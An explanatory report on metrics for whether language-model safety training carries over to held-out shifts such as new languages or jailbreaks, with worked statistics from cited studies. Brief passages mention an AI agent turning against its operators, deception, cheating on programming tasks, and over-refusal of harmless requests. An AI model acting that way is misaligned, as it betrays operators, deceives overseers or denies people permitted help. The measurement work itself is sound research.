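# Metrics for reporting how well safety training generalizes to held-out shifts

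## The four failure rates behind every transfer figure

A language model trained only to predict text will often help with a phishing email as readily as with a recipe. Safety training is further training meant to change this. Developers commonly show the model harmful requests with refusals, or pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, and adjust the model until it favours the safe answer. Because nobody can list every harmful request in advance, they train on some thousands of examples and hope that the model will behave as well on requests the examples did not cover.

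Developers evaluate safety training with two kinds of test set. An in-distribution test set contains new items of the same kind as the training data. If the training data are English requests for help with fraud, the test items are other English requests for help with fraud. A held-out shift is a test set that differs from the training data in a known way, such as language, topic or attack style, and that developers keep out of training. For example, the fraud requests might be in Zulu, or inside a jailbreak, which is text written to stop a model from refusing. Each test gives a failure rate, the share of items on which the model behaves unsafely. When an improvement on the first test also appears on the second, researchers say that the training transfers, or generalizes.

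Transfer matters because a good in-distribution result can come from training that changed little beyond the test. Anthropic describes such a case on its Alignment Science blog. Its researchers trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of their own evaluations, which tests whether a model working as an autonomous agent turns against its operators. The rate of bad behaviour fell on that evaluation but not on automated audits held out from training. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes it harder to detect. Other training did carry over, including training on documents about the written principles for its Claude models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of extra training documents was visible close to the training distribution and faded further away.

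### Two models, two test sets

Every transfer figure starts from a two-by-two table of failure rates. The rows are the model before the safety training under study (the untrained baseline) and the same model afterwards. The columns are the two test sets.

| | In-distribution test set | Held-out shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | B_in | B_shift |
| Trained model | T_in | T_shift |

The difference down each column is the gain on that test set in percentage points, B_in − T_in on the left and B_shift − T_shift on the right. The difference along the bottom row is the raw gap, T_shift − T_in, which leaves out the model's starting failure rates. The retained share, (B_shift − T_shift) / (B_in − T_in), needs all four rates. Readers therefore can't calculate the retained share if a paper omits the top row, and they can't calculate either the raw gap or the retained share if it omits the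 left column.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) report all four failure rates in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They trained open models to refuse harmful requests in 44 languages, then tested them on translated requests in 43 of those languages (all except English) and in 16 languages absent from the training data. Before this training, one of the models, Olmo-3-7B, failed on 24.3% of requests in the trained languages and 15.1% in the held-out ones. Afterwards, it failed on 2.8% and 3.3%, respectively. The trained-language tests are in-distribution only in language, because every test request derives from HarmBench, which the authors kept out of training. The "before" model had already received some safety training, so its failure rates are not a baseline for a model with none.

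The top row of that example matters because Olmo-3-7B already failed less often in the held-out languages than in the training languages before the new training began, while Llama-3.1-8B failed on 16.0% of requests in both groups. The paper does not explain the difference. It may be that a model with poor Welsh or Armenian cannot give much harmful help in them (Olmo's starting rates there were 4.1% and 5.4%). Amharic, a training language, would fit that guess. Olmo's failure rate in it rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, which is not visible in the average of 2.8%.

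Two invented methods, A and B, will serve as a running example. Both start from the same untrained model.

| | In-distribution test set | Held-out shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 60% | 30% |
| After method A | 10% | 15% |
| After method B | 40% | 20% |

Method A produces the safer model on both test sets. Its failure rate is 10% in distribution and 15% under the shift, compared with 40% and 20% for method B. If the two models are otherwise equally useful, there is no reason to deploy method B's, yet some transfer figures rank method B higher.

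### One meaning of "failure" in all four cells

Subtracting or dividing these rates makes sense only if "failure" means the same thing in each cell. Researchers rarely read all the answers themselves. They usually have a second language model, called a judge, label each answer safe or unsafe, and judges apply different standards. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other judges rescore a sample of 5,000 answers. Their main judge was the strictest of the three, since it also counted partly compliant answers as failures. For Apertus-8B, another of their models, training lowered the failure rate on HarmBench by 8.4 points under the main judge, and by 13.1 and 6.5 points under the other two. The rate fell under all three, but the largest drop was twice the smallest. Because transfer figures depend on the size of the drop, a table whose columns were scored by different judges would be close to meaningless.

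Keeping a single judge does not fully solve the problem, because the same judge can be accurate on one kind of answer and poor on another. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a judge that told refusals from compliant answers with 98% accuracy on 120 validation examples. When the same judge was used to measure false refusals, its agreement with human labels was only 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge built to measure false refusals reached 0.81.

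*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit, which compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers. Accuracy varied with the attack, the harm category and the model that wrote the answer. On plain harmful requests without a jailbreak, one widely used judge was right about 45% of the time for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for answers from a larger Gemma model, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy would be higher in ordinary use, because the audit included only answers that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful and so left out the clean refusals that make up most of a safe model's output. The variation is more worrying here than the low accuracy, because the rows of the two-by-two table compare two models and the columns compare two kinds of request. Suppose a judge raises no false alarms but catches 90% of unsafe answers in distribution and only 50%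 under the shift. A model with a true failure rate of 20% on both sets will then show 18% and 10%, and will look safer on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request would have a 0% failure rate in both cells of the bottom row but would be useless. Papers therefore need to report the four failure rates together with the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

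Safety training also makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal across 32 leading systems, meaning that safer models tended to over-refuse more. Neuwinger and colleagues measured over-refusal on harmless versions of their test requests, made by replacing the dangerous words with innocent ones. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B had the same failure rate on the translated HarmBench requests, 0.4%, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless versions, while Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%.

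Over-refusal can also change on unfamiliar requests, so one figure for familiar requests is not enough. Training barely changed how often Olmo-3-7B refused the harmless twins in English (10.3% before, 10.1% after), but in the other languages its over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. That is a large rise, though some of it may be refusals that a person would endorse, since human raters in the same study agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

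### What a published study reports

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) is a careful study that still leaves much of the table blank. It starts from three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety behaviour other developers had removed. It trains them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model a request with one safe and one unsafe answer and raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one. Standard DPO takes these pairs in random order. The paper's variant, Staged-Competence, sorts them from easy to hard and works through them in three stages. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer before DPO training is closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one.

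The held-out requests come from three public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, and they differ measurably from the training data. A simple classifier told training requests from test requests almost perfectly, scoring 0.964 to 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.503 when separating two halves of the training data. Harm categories that each make up less than 5% of the training requests account for 39% of the test requests.

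Averaged over the three models and, on the right, the three collections, the results are as follows.

| | In-distribution test set | Held-out shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | missing | 84.9% |
| Standard DPO | missing (reward accuracy 86.2%) | 23.5% |
| Staged-Competence | missing (reward accuracy 88.0%) | 9.9% |

According to the abstract, Staged-Competence cuts harmful responses out of distribution by 13.6 percentage points. That is the drop from 23.5% with standard DPO, which is itself safety training, to 9.9%. Against the untrained baseline the drop is 75.0 points, of which standard DPO alone achieves 61.4. The 13.6-point figure is the right one for judging whether the order of the examples helps, but a quick reader of the abstract could mistake it for the gain from safety training.

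The failure rates in the right-hand column depend on a judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose labels matched human labels on 93% of the 200 answers that Kumar and colleagues checked. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were unsafe answers that the judge had labeled safe, so the reported rates are probably too low. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their comparison is, if anything, conservative, which follows if the judge misses the same fraction of unsafe answers from every model. But those 13 errors came from 100 answers that the judge had labeled safe. If the same fraction of every trained model's judged-safe answers were unsafe, the true rate for Staged-Competence would be above 21% and its lead over standard DPO would shrink to about 12 points. The paper does not break the errors down by model, so it is hard to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

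Over-refusal looks like a minor concern here. No trained model refused more than 1.6% of the requests in XSTest, a set of safe requests that look unsafe. The paper gives no XSTest figure for the untrained models.

The left-hand column contains reward accuracy, not failure rates. The authors report it on their in-distribution test set as the share of test pairs in which the trained model assigns a higher probability to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. A failure rate is based on answers the model writes itself, and a model can correctly rank two answers that somebody else wrote but still write a harmful one. Subtracting the 88.0% accuracy from 100% therefore doesn't give a 12% failure rate.

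A reader can therefore compute the gain under the shift and any other figure that needs only the two shifted cells, such as the relative reduction in failures there. The raw gap can't be computed because T_in is missing, and the retained share can't be computed because B_in is missing as well. The nearest substitute in the paper is a split of the held-out requests by harm category. After Staged-Competence, models failed on 4.4% of requests in categories common in the training data and 7.5% in the rarer ones. But both groups come from the held-out collections, and the split doesn't include results for untrained models. The missing rates could have been measured without a new experiment, because the authors already had 2,185 in-distribution test pairs and could have used the same judge to score each model's own answers to those requests before and after training.

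## The raw generalization gap

The simplest transfer figure is the raw gap, T_shift − T_in. A positive gap means the model fails more often on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones. In the running example, the gap is 15 − 10 = +5 points for method A and 20 − 40 = −20 points for method B. A's model fails less often on both test sets, but a reader who takes a small or negative gap as a sign of good transfer would pick B.

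Computing the raw gap requires only the finished model's two failure rates, so outsiders can compute it for a commercial model even when the developer keeps earlier versions private. It is also useful for predicting failures under the shift. Someone who knows that A's model fails on 10% of familiar requests can add the gap of 5 points and expect it to fail on 15% of shifted ones. But the raw gap is misleading as a measure of what the training achieved.

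### The gap that existed before training

B's training lowered the failure rate by 20 points in distribution but by only 10 under the shift. Its gap is still −20 points because the shifted requests were easier from the start, so the negative gap doesn't mean that training worked better on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones. The untrained model failed on 60% of the in-distribution items and 30% of the shifted ones, which gives it a raw gap of −30 points, better than A's or B's, even though it had no safety training.

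The gap after training therefore mixes two things: how hard the shifted set was for the model beforehand, and how much of the training's effect failed to carry over. Subtracting the gap before training separates them:

(T_shift − T_in) − (B_shift − B_in) = (B_in − T_in) − (B_shift − T_shift)

The two sides are equal because they contain the same four rates with the same signs. The left side is the gap after training minus the gap before. The right side is the in-distribution gain minus the shifted gain, which is the improvement, in points, that did not carry over. For method A, the left side is 5 − (−30) = 35 and the right side is 50 − 15 = 35. For method B, the left side is −20 − (−30) = 10 and the right side is 20 − 10 = 10.

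This difference of differences is the better measure of lost effect because the starting difficulty of the test sets cancels out. If training changes nothing, it is zero, while the raw gap in this example would stay at −30. If a researcher switches to a harder shifted set, on which the model fails 10 points more often both before and after training, the raw gap rises by 10 points and the difference of differences doesn't change.

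*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning rather than safety, shows how much this can matter with real data. It trained language models on arithmetic word problems that take one to five reasoning steps and tested them on problems that take up to 18. The results below are for its smallest Llama model, averaged over difficulty levels and restated as error rates.

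| Reasoning steps | Errors before training | Errors after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (in distribution) | 36.4% | 3.8% | 32.6 points |
| 6 to 10 (shift) | 83.4% | 29.8% | 53.6 points |
| 11 to 18 (larger shift) | 97% | 73% | 24 points |

After training, the raw gap is 26 points for problems with 6 to 10 steps and 69 points for the longest problems. Mordig and colleagues note that their models are consistently more accurate in distribution, and they take this as a sign that language models struggle to learn the underlying rules. For this model, the 26-point gap is weak evidence of that, because the gap was 47 points before training, and training removed more errors on the 6-to-10-step problems than on the easy ones. On the longest problems, the gap was already about 60 points before training, so only about 9 points of it come from training gains that didn't carry over.

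The difference of differences also has a weakness, because it compares gains in points when the two test sets may not have the same number of points to gain. In the running example, the untrained model fails on only 30% of the shifted items, so no method can gain more than 30 points there. Method A gained 50 points in distribution, so at least 20 of its 35 "lost" points were impossible to keep. Method B gained only 20 points in distribution and could in principle have matched that under the shift. B scores better, with 10 lost points to A's 35, mainly because A had more to lose. The reasoning example has the opposite bias, since the model had only 36 points of error to remove on the easy problems.

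The extra subtraction also makes the result somewhat less precise. With 500 items in each test set, A's raw gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so a measured gap of +5 is only a little more than two standard errors from zero. The difference of differences combines four measured rates, and its standard error is about 3.7 points if the four are independent. The standard error is usually somewhat smaller, because the untrained and trained models answer the same items and tend to fail on the same ones.

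### Small gaps in bad models

The raw gap is zero for a model that complies with every harmful request, because it fails 100% of the time on both test sets. It is also zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that is both useful and safe everywhere, so the gap alone can't be used to distinguish these three models.

Worse training can also shrink the gap. If the developer stops method A's training early, the in-distribution failure rate might end at 15% instead of 10% while the shifted rate stays at 15%. The gap would fall from 5 points to zero, although no user would be safer and some would be less safe. Subtracting the baseline does not fix this, because the smaller in-distribution gain also improves the difference of differences, from 35 points to 30. A team that picked the checkpoint with the smallest gap would tend to pick an undertrained one. The simplest protection is to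 report the shifted failure rate next to any gap, since a method that shrinks the gap without lowering that rate has not made the model safer under the shift.

### Errors that cancel within an average

All four failure rates are averages over many items, so opposite changes on individual items can cancel out. The clearest demonstration comes from research on benchmark contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Several methods try to undo this inflation while the model is answering. Researchers had judged these methods by comparing the treated model's average score with that of a clean model that had never seen the questions. They took a small difference as a sign that the method had restored the model's real ability.

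In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) instead compared the two models question by question. They contaminated a Llama-2 model with about half of the 1,319 school maths problems in a popular test set, then sampled 50 answers to every question to estimate how likely each model was to solve it. With a method called LNE-blocking, the treated model's average was only 2.1 points from the clean model's, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Questions on which the treated model still did too well contributed 10.4 points, and questions on which the method had pushed it too low contributed 8.4. Without the cancellation, the errors total 18.8 points.

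The choice of metric changed the ranking. LNE-blocking came first of four methods on the old measure. Hou and colleagues recommend a metric that also keeps the many questions the clean model rarely solves from dominating the average. On that metric, LNE-blocking came third and was only slightly better than no treatment. Hou and colleagues' own method came first on the new metric, so some caution about the ranking is sensible. The cancellation is simple arithmetic and does not depend on which method ranks first.

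The same thing can happen in safety training. Suppose the untrained model fails on 30 of 100 shifted items and method A's model fails on 15. Training may have fixed 15 items and broken none, or it may have fixed 27 and broken 12 that used to be safe. The failure rates, the gap and the difference of differences are the same in both cases, but a developer would want to know about the 12 new failures. In a real case, a falling average across languages hid a rise in Olmo-3-7B's failures in Amharic.

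Researchers who keep item-level results can report how many items the training fixed and how many it broke. To do this well, they need several answers per item, because a model may answer the same request safely once and unsafely the next time. Hou and colleagues compared two runs of the same model and found an average difference per question of 19 points with one answer per question in each run, and 4 points with 50. A single-answer comparison would have counted much of that noise as real change.

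Only some shifts allow items to be compared across the two test sets, as opposed to before and after training. A request that has been translated or placed inside a jailbreak can be compared with the original, but a request on a new topic has no counterpart in the other set.

### A published gap for four training methods

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, use the raw gap to measure generalization. A judge model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the score is the share of answers it rates at least as good as the reference. The gap is the in-distribution score minus the score on the shifted set. They reverse the order of subtraction used in this report because higher scores are better, so a positive gap still means worse performance under the shift. They write that a smaller gap indicates stronger robustness.

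They began with a LLaMA-7B model that could follow instructions but had seen no safety data, which they call the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning). They then trained it on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety data with each of four methods:

- DPO, the method that Kumar and colleagues also used.
- PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model scores the answers.
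- KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad.
- ORPO, which combines imitation of good answers with a penalty for bad ones.

A fifth option, best-of-N, leaves the SFT model as it is, samples 16 answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

The in-distribution requests come from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which also supplied the safety training data. The shifted requests come from the BeaverTails and DataAdvisor datasets. The table gives safety scores, in percent, at the lower of the two randomness settings that Janiak and colleagues tested.

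| | In distribution | BeaverTails | Gap | DataAdvisor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 87.4 | 60.3 | 27.1 | 38.6 | 48.8 |
| Best-of-N | 90.3 | 63.4 | 26.9 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| ORPO | 94.0 | 73.1 | 20.9 | 66.5 | 27.5 |
| KTO | 96.3 | 78.5 | 17.7 | 75.3 | 21.0 |
| PPO | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 99.5 | −4.6 |
| DPO | 98.2 | 90.5 | 7.7 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

The four training methods rank the same by gap as by safety on the shifted set. DPO ranks first on BeaverTails and PPO ranks first on DataAdvisor, with KTO third and ORPO last on both. The two rankings also match at the higher randomness setting.

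But this agreement depends on the data. The four methods' in-distribution scores lie within about 4 points of each other, while their scores on the shifted sets spread over 17 points on BeaverTails and 33 on DataAdvisor. When in-distribution scores are nearly constant, differences in the gap come almost entirely from the shifted scores, so reporting the gap adds almost nothing. The gap can mislead when the shifted scores are close. Best-of-N is safer than the SFT model on all three test sets, yet it has the larger gap on DataAdvisor, 49.3 points to 48.8. This reversal is tiny and disappears at the higher randomness setting.

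The gap is a less reliable measure of what each method's training did. Janiak and colleagues say ORPO generalizes worst, with safety that drops sharply on unfamiliar data. They also publish the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, which is close to the failure rate used here. Because they include the SFT model, these figures complete the two-by-two table for both shifts.

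| | In distribution | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| After ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| Gain | 10.0 points | 18.9 points | 41.3 points |

ORPO's raw gaps are large, at 31.6 and 42.7 points, but they were larger before safety training, at 40.5 and 74.0 points. ORPO's training improved results by more points on the unfamiliar requests than on the familiar ones, so the difference of differences is negative for both shifts. The same is true of the other three training methods. ORPO still looks like the worst of the four because its gains on the shifted sets are the smallest, but its large gap mostly predates safety training.

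However, this result doesn't show that ORPO's training transferred more than fully, because the SFT model failed on only 17.4% of the in-distribution requests, so no method could have gained more than 17.4 points there. That low starting rate may come from how the researchers built the test set. They kept only requests for which both answers were marked safe, which probably selects for milder requests, whereas the training requests had one safe and one unsafe answer. The "in-distribution" items may therefore be easier than the training data, and part of every gap in the table would then reflect that choice. The researchers say that safety datasets cover so many subjects that it is hard to define a clean shift between them.

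The composite safety score also understates the gaps. It combines harmful answers, a broader harmlessness rating and refusals of harmless requests, and the published figures fit a plain average of the three. The SFT model almost never refused a harmless request, so a third of its score was close to perfect on every set. Its gap on DataAdvisor is 48.8 points by the composite score and 74.0 points by harmful answers alone.

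### Effective robustness

Image recognition researchers faced the same difficulty several years ago. They compared a model with many other models instead of with its own earlier version.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical classifiers. One is 80% accurate on the standard test and 75% accurate under a shift. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5, and Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust. They argue that standard accuracy is a confounder, because models that do better on the standard test usually do better under the shift too. Robustness should therefore be judged by whether a model is more accurate under the shift than its standard accuracy would predict.

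To find out what to expect, they tested 204 image classifiers and fitted a curve to the 78 that had no special training for robustness. The curve, β, gives the usual shifted accuracy for any standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness, ρ, is its distance above or below the curve:

ρ = (accuracy under the shift) − β(standard accuracy)

The fit was very close for some shifts. On a set of new photographs gathered to reproduce the original test, standard accuracy explained almost all of the variation between standard models (r² of 1.00 after rounding). On three other sets, the r² was between 0.83 and 0.95.

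The researchers fit a straight line after stretching both axes with the logit function, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). In full, the curve is

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

where w and b are the fitted slope and intercept. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through the raw percentages would eventually predict impossible values. A point of accuracy also means more near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The logit gives the second step almost four times the length of the first. On the stretched axes, the results for many image models fall close to a straight line.

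For safety, the share of safe answers can replace accuracy. Suppose many models have been tested on the two sets in the running example, and the line fitted on the logit scale has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1.05. (These values are invented, and chosen so that the untrained model lies exactly on the line.) Method A's model is safe on 90% of in-distribution items. The line predicts 89.6% under the shift, but the model is safe on 85%, so its effective robustness is −4.6 points. Method B's model is safe on 60% in distribution. The line predicts 77.8% under the shift and the model reaches 80%, so its effective robustness is +2.2 points. B again scores higher, although A's model is safer on both sets.

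The raw gap and the difference of differences are both special cases of this calculation. If the curve predicts that shifted safety will equal in-distribution safety, the residual is the raw gap with its sign reversed. If the curve also adds the 30 points by which the untrained model is safer under the shift than in distribution, the residual is the difference of differences with its sign reversed. In both cases, the analyst assumes that each point of safety gained in distribution should bring exactly one point under the shift. Effective robustness instead estimates this relationship from other models, which is an improvement if the estimate is good.

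A model can have high effective robustness and still be worse than the one it replaced, so Taori and colleagues paired the measure with relative robustness, which is accuracy under the shift with the new training minus accuracy under the shift without it. Here, this is the gain on the held-out shift, which is 15 points for A and 10 points for B. They say a useful method should score above zero on both measures. On one set of video frames, for example, classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than expected under the shift only because they had become less accurate to begin with.

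### Models with different training data

The fitted curve works only if "in distribution" means the same thing for every model on it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the test set was drawn from YFCC. In both cases, the models less familiar with the in-distribution test data scored lower on it, so the curve predicted lower accuracy for them under shift, and they exceeded that prediction.

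Their correction is to predict shifted accuracy from two in-distribution tests at once, one for each kind of training data. The line becomes a plane:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

where x and y are the accuracies on the two tests. Most of the apparent advantage then disappeared. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to zero. The predictions also became much better. On a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the share of variation explained rose from 22% to 98% when Shi and colleagues put ImageNet models, LAION models and models trained on both into one fit.

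The same error can occur in safety comparisons. If one developer trains on harmful requests in plain English and another trains on jailbreaks, then a plain-English test is in distribution for the first developer's model and partly a shift for the second's. The correction requires knowing what each model trained on, and Shi and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to large models with private training data. That rules out most comparisons between commercial systems, but a research group that trains all of its own models can still use the correction.

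### Whether such a curve would work for safety

Effective robustness is informative only if in-distribution results predict shifted results reasonably well across models. The best available evidence on safety is discouraging. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026), which is mainly about a training method, compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The evaluations covered deception, sycophancy, compliance with harmful requests, cheating on programming tasks and other behaviour. Across all pairs of evaluations, the average rank correlation was 0.107, where 1 means that both evaluations put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

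Jagadeesh and colleagues stress that this average correlation is more than chance would produce. When they shuffled the scores at random, the average stayed between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials, so the evaluations do seem to share something. That reading is reasonable, but a correlation can be real and still be far too weak for prediction. For a typical pair of these evaluations, a model's rank on one would give little idea of its rank on the other. A curve fitted to their scores would be nearly flat, with wide scatter around it, and a model's distance from the curve would mostly reflect that scatter.

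However, the figure may understate what is possible, because most of the 528 pairs compare evaluations of quite different behaviour. A held-out shift in language or attack style changes the form of the request but keeps the behaviour the same, and the OpenAI researchers report that evaluations meant to measure the same thing often correlated strongly. The figure for any single pair is also rough, because with only thirteen models, two unrelated evaluations can easily show a correlation of 0.3 in either direction.

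The results of Janiak and colleagues suggest that a curve is more likely to fit within one study, where the models share a base and the tests concern the same behaviour. Across the six systems in their table, the rank correlation between in-distribution safety and safety under the shift is 0.94 for BeaverTails and 0.83 for DataAdvisor. Six systems are too few to fit a curve with confidence, but one of them, PPO, is the kind of case that effective robustness is meant to identify, because it is clearly safer under the shift than its in-distribution score would suggest. PPO is slightly less safe than KTO in distribution (94.9 versus 96.3) but far safer on DataAdvisor (99.5 versus 75.3).

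A safety team could produce enough models for a proper fit by training one base model on different fractions of its safety data, as Shi and colleagues did with images. It would also need to check that a single line fits the results. Taori and colleagues found one shift where a line did not fit, a set containing only images that the classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these images, while for stronger models each extra point of standard accuracy brought at least 8 points on the filtered set. Jailbreak collections may behave similarly if their makers kept only the prompts that defeated a particular model. A single line fitted to models both weaker and stronger than that model would then predict badly for all of them.

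## The share of the in-distribution gain that is retained

The difference of differences counts lost points, so it penalizes a method for gaining many points in distribution. The retained share avoids this by dividing the gain under the shift by the in-distribution gain.

Method A gained 50 points in distribution and 15 under the shift, so it retained 15/50, or 30%. Method B gained 20 points in distribution and 10 under the shift, so it retained 10/20, or 50%. A share of 100% means that training lowered the failure rate by as many points on the shifted set as on the familiar one, and a share of 0% means that none of the improvement carried over.

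The share can predict the effect of further training only if the two gains stay in proportion. In that case, if B's developer expects to gain another 10 points in distribution, a share of 50% implies another 5 points under the shift. But the proportion can change during training. Suppose A's developer saved a copy of the model partway through training, and the copy failed on 40% of in-distribution items and 20% of shifted ones. Those are the same figures as B's, so the copy has a retained share of 50%. The rest of A's training gained 30 points in distribution and only 5 under the shift, which lowered the share to 30% even though the model became safer on both test sets.

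B's share might therefore be higher only because B's training stopped sooner. Comparing shares is fairest when the models have similar in-distribution gains, and a developer who keeps several checkpoints of each model can usually find a suitable pair.

### Shares above 100% and below zero

The share exceeds 100% when training lowers the failure rate by more percentage points under the shift than in distribution. This usually means that the failure rate before training was higher on the shifted set, as it was for all four training methods that Janiak and colleagues compared. Each method would score above 100% on both shifts in their study.

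A negative share normally means that the model became safer in distribution but less safe under the shift. The sign is only reliable if the in-distribution gain is positive. Suppose training raises the failure rate from 60% to 70% in distribution and from 30% to 35% under the shift. The gains are −10 and −5 points, so the share is 50%, the same as method B's.

Very small in-distribution gains cause a different problem, because the results on a few items can then change the share greatly. If a model improves by 1 point in distribution and 3 points under the shift, its retained share is 300%. On a test set of 200 items, 1 point is two items. If the model had failed two more in-distribution items, the denominator would be zero and the share undefined.

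### The upper limit

The gain under the shift can't exceed the untrained model's failure rate on the same items, so the largest possible share for a given in-distribution gain is

upper limit = B_shift / (B_in − T_in)

For method A, this is 30/50, or 60%. A's model could have refused every harmful request in the shifted set and its developer would still have had to report that 40% of the gain was lost. For method B, the limit is 30/20, or 150%. A therefore reached half of its limit and B reached a third. (This fraction of the limit is the same as the relative reduction in failures under the shift.)

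A low share can mean that the training did not carry over, or that the model rarely failed under the shift even before training. The limit helps to distinguish the two. Suppose A's developer also tests a milder shift, on which the untrained model fails on 10% of items and the trained model on 5%. Training has again halved the failures, but the retained share is only 5/50, or 10%, because the limit is now 20%. A developer who ranked several shifts by retained share could easily conclude that training transferred worst to the requests on which the model was already safest before training.

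### Sampling error

The share is a ratio of two differences, each with its own sampling error. A failure rate p measured on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the squared standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the sum of their squared standard errors. With 200 items in each cell, A's gains have a standard error of 4.1 points both in distribution and under the shift. B's have standard errors of 4.9 points in distribution and 4.3 points under the shift.

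The delta method, a standard approximation for the error of a calculated quantity, combines these as follows:

standard error of share ≈ √(s_shift² + share² × s_in²) / (B_in − T_in)

where s_shift and s_in are the standard errors of the two gains. The result is 8.6 percentage points for A and 24.7 for B. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so A's share lies between 13% and 47% and B's lies between 2% and 98%.

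The errors in B's gains are only slightly larger than those in A's. B's interval is almost three times as wide mainly because the formula divides B's errors by 20 points and A's by 50. A method with a modest in-distribution gain will have an imprecise share even if its failure rates are measured fairly precisely. A's entire interval lies inside B's, so there is little reason to believe from these data that B retained more.

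Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take about 560 items per cell for A and about 4,700 for B. Many public collections of harmful requests have only a few hundred.

### Fieller's interval and the bootstrap

The delta method always gives an interval that is symmetric around the estimate. The true uncertainty is lopsided when the in-distribution gain is small, because a slightly smaller denominator raises the ratio by more than a slightly larger one lowers it. Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, deals with this by avoiding the division. It takes each possible value θ of the share in turn. If θ is the true share, then the shifted gain minus θ times the in-distribution gain should be zero apart from sampling error. The interval contains every θ that passes this test:

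(shifted gain − θ × in-distribution gain)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_shift² + θ² × s_in²)

For example, at θ = 100%, the difference for method B is 10 − 20 = −10 points, with a standard error of 6.5 points. That is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so Fieller's interval includes 100%, although the delta method's interval does not. Solving for the end points gives the third row of this table.

| | Method A | Method B |
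|---|---|---|
| Retained share | 30% | 50% |
| Delta method | 13% to 47% | 2% to 98% |
| Fieller's method | 14% to 48% | 8% to 122% |
| Delta method, paired items, no new failures | 19% to 41% | 25% to 75% |

The delta method and Fieller's method almost agree for A, whose in-distribution gain is 12 standard errors from zero, and differ more for B, whose gain is 4 standard errors from zero. The choice between them matters most when the gain is hard to distinguish from zero. Suppose method C lowers the failure rate from 60% to 55% in distribution and from 30% to 25% under the shift. Its share is 100%, and the delta method gives an interval from −161% to 361%. Fieller's method correctly excludes no value, because these data can't rule out an in-distribution gain of zero. With 200 items per cell and a baseline near 60%, this can happen to any method that gains less than about 10 points in distribution.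 The developer should then report the two gains and leave out the ratio.

The bootstrap replaces these formulas with simulation. A computer draws 200 items at random from each test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share from them. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The formulas above assume that items are independent, so the bootstrap is useful when they are not. If a test set contains ten translations of each request, for instance, the computer can draw each request together with all its translations. However, if the trained model never failed in the original test, it will never fail in a resample either, and the interval will be too narrow. If the in-distribution gain is close to zero, some rounds will have tiny or negative denominators, and the interval will look more informative than it is. Fieller's method is safer in that case.

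Each draw should keep an item's results from the untrained and trained models together. The two models tend to fail on the same items, so an unusually hard sample raises both failure rates and changes the gain much less. Drawing separate items for each model ignores this overlap and usually makes the interval too wide. The last row of the table shows the most favourable case, in which the trained model never fails on an item that the untrained model handled safely. B's interval shrinks from 2%–98% to 25%–75% with the same 200 items. The formulas can also use the pairing if the analyst calculates the standard error of each gain from the item-by-item changes.

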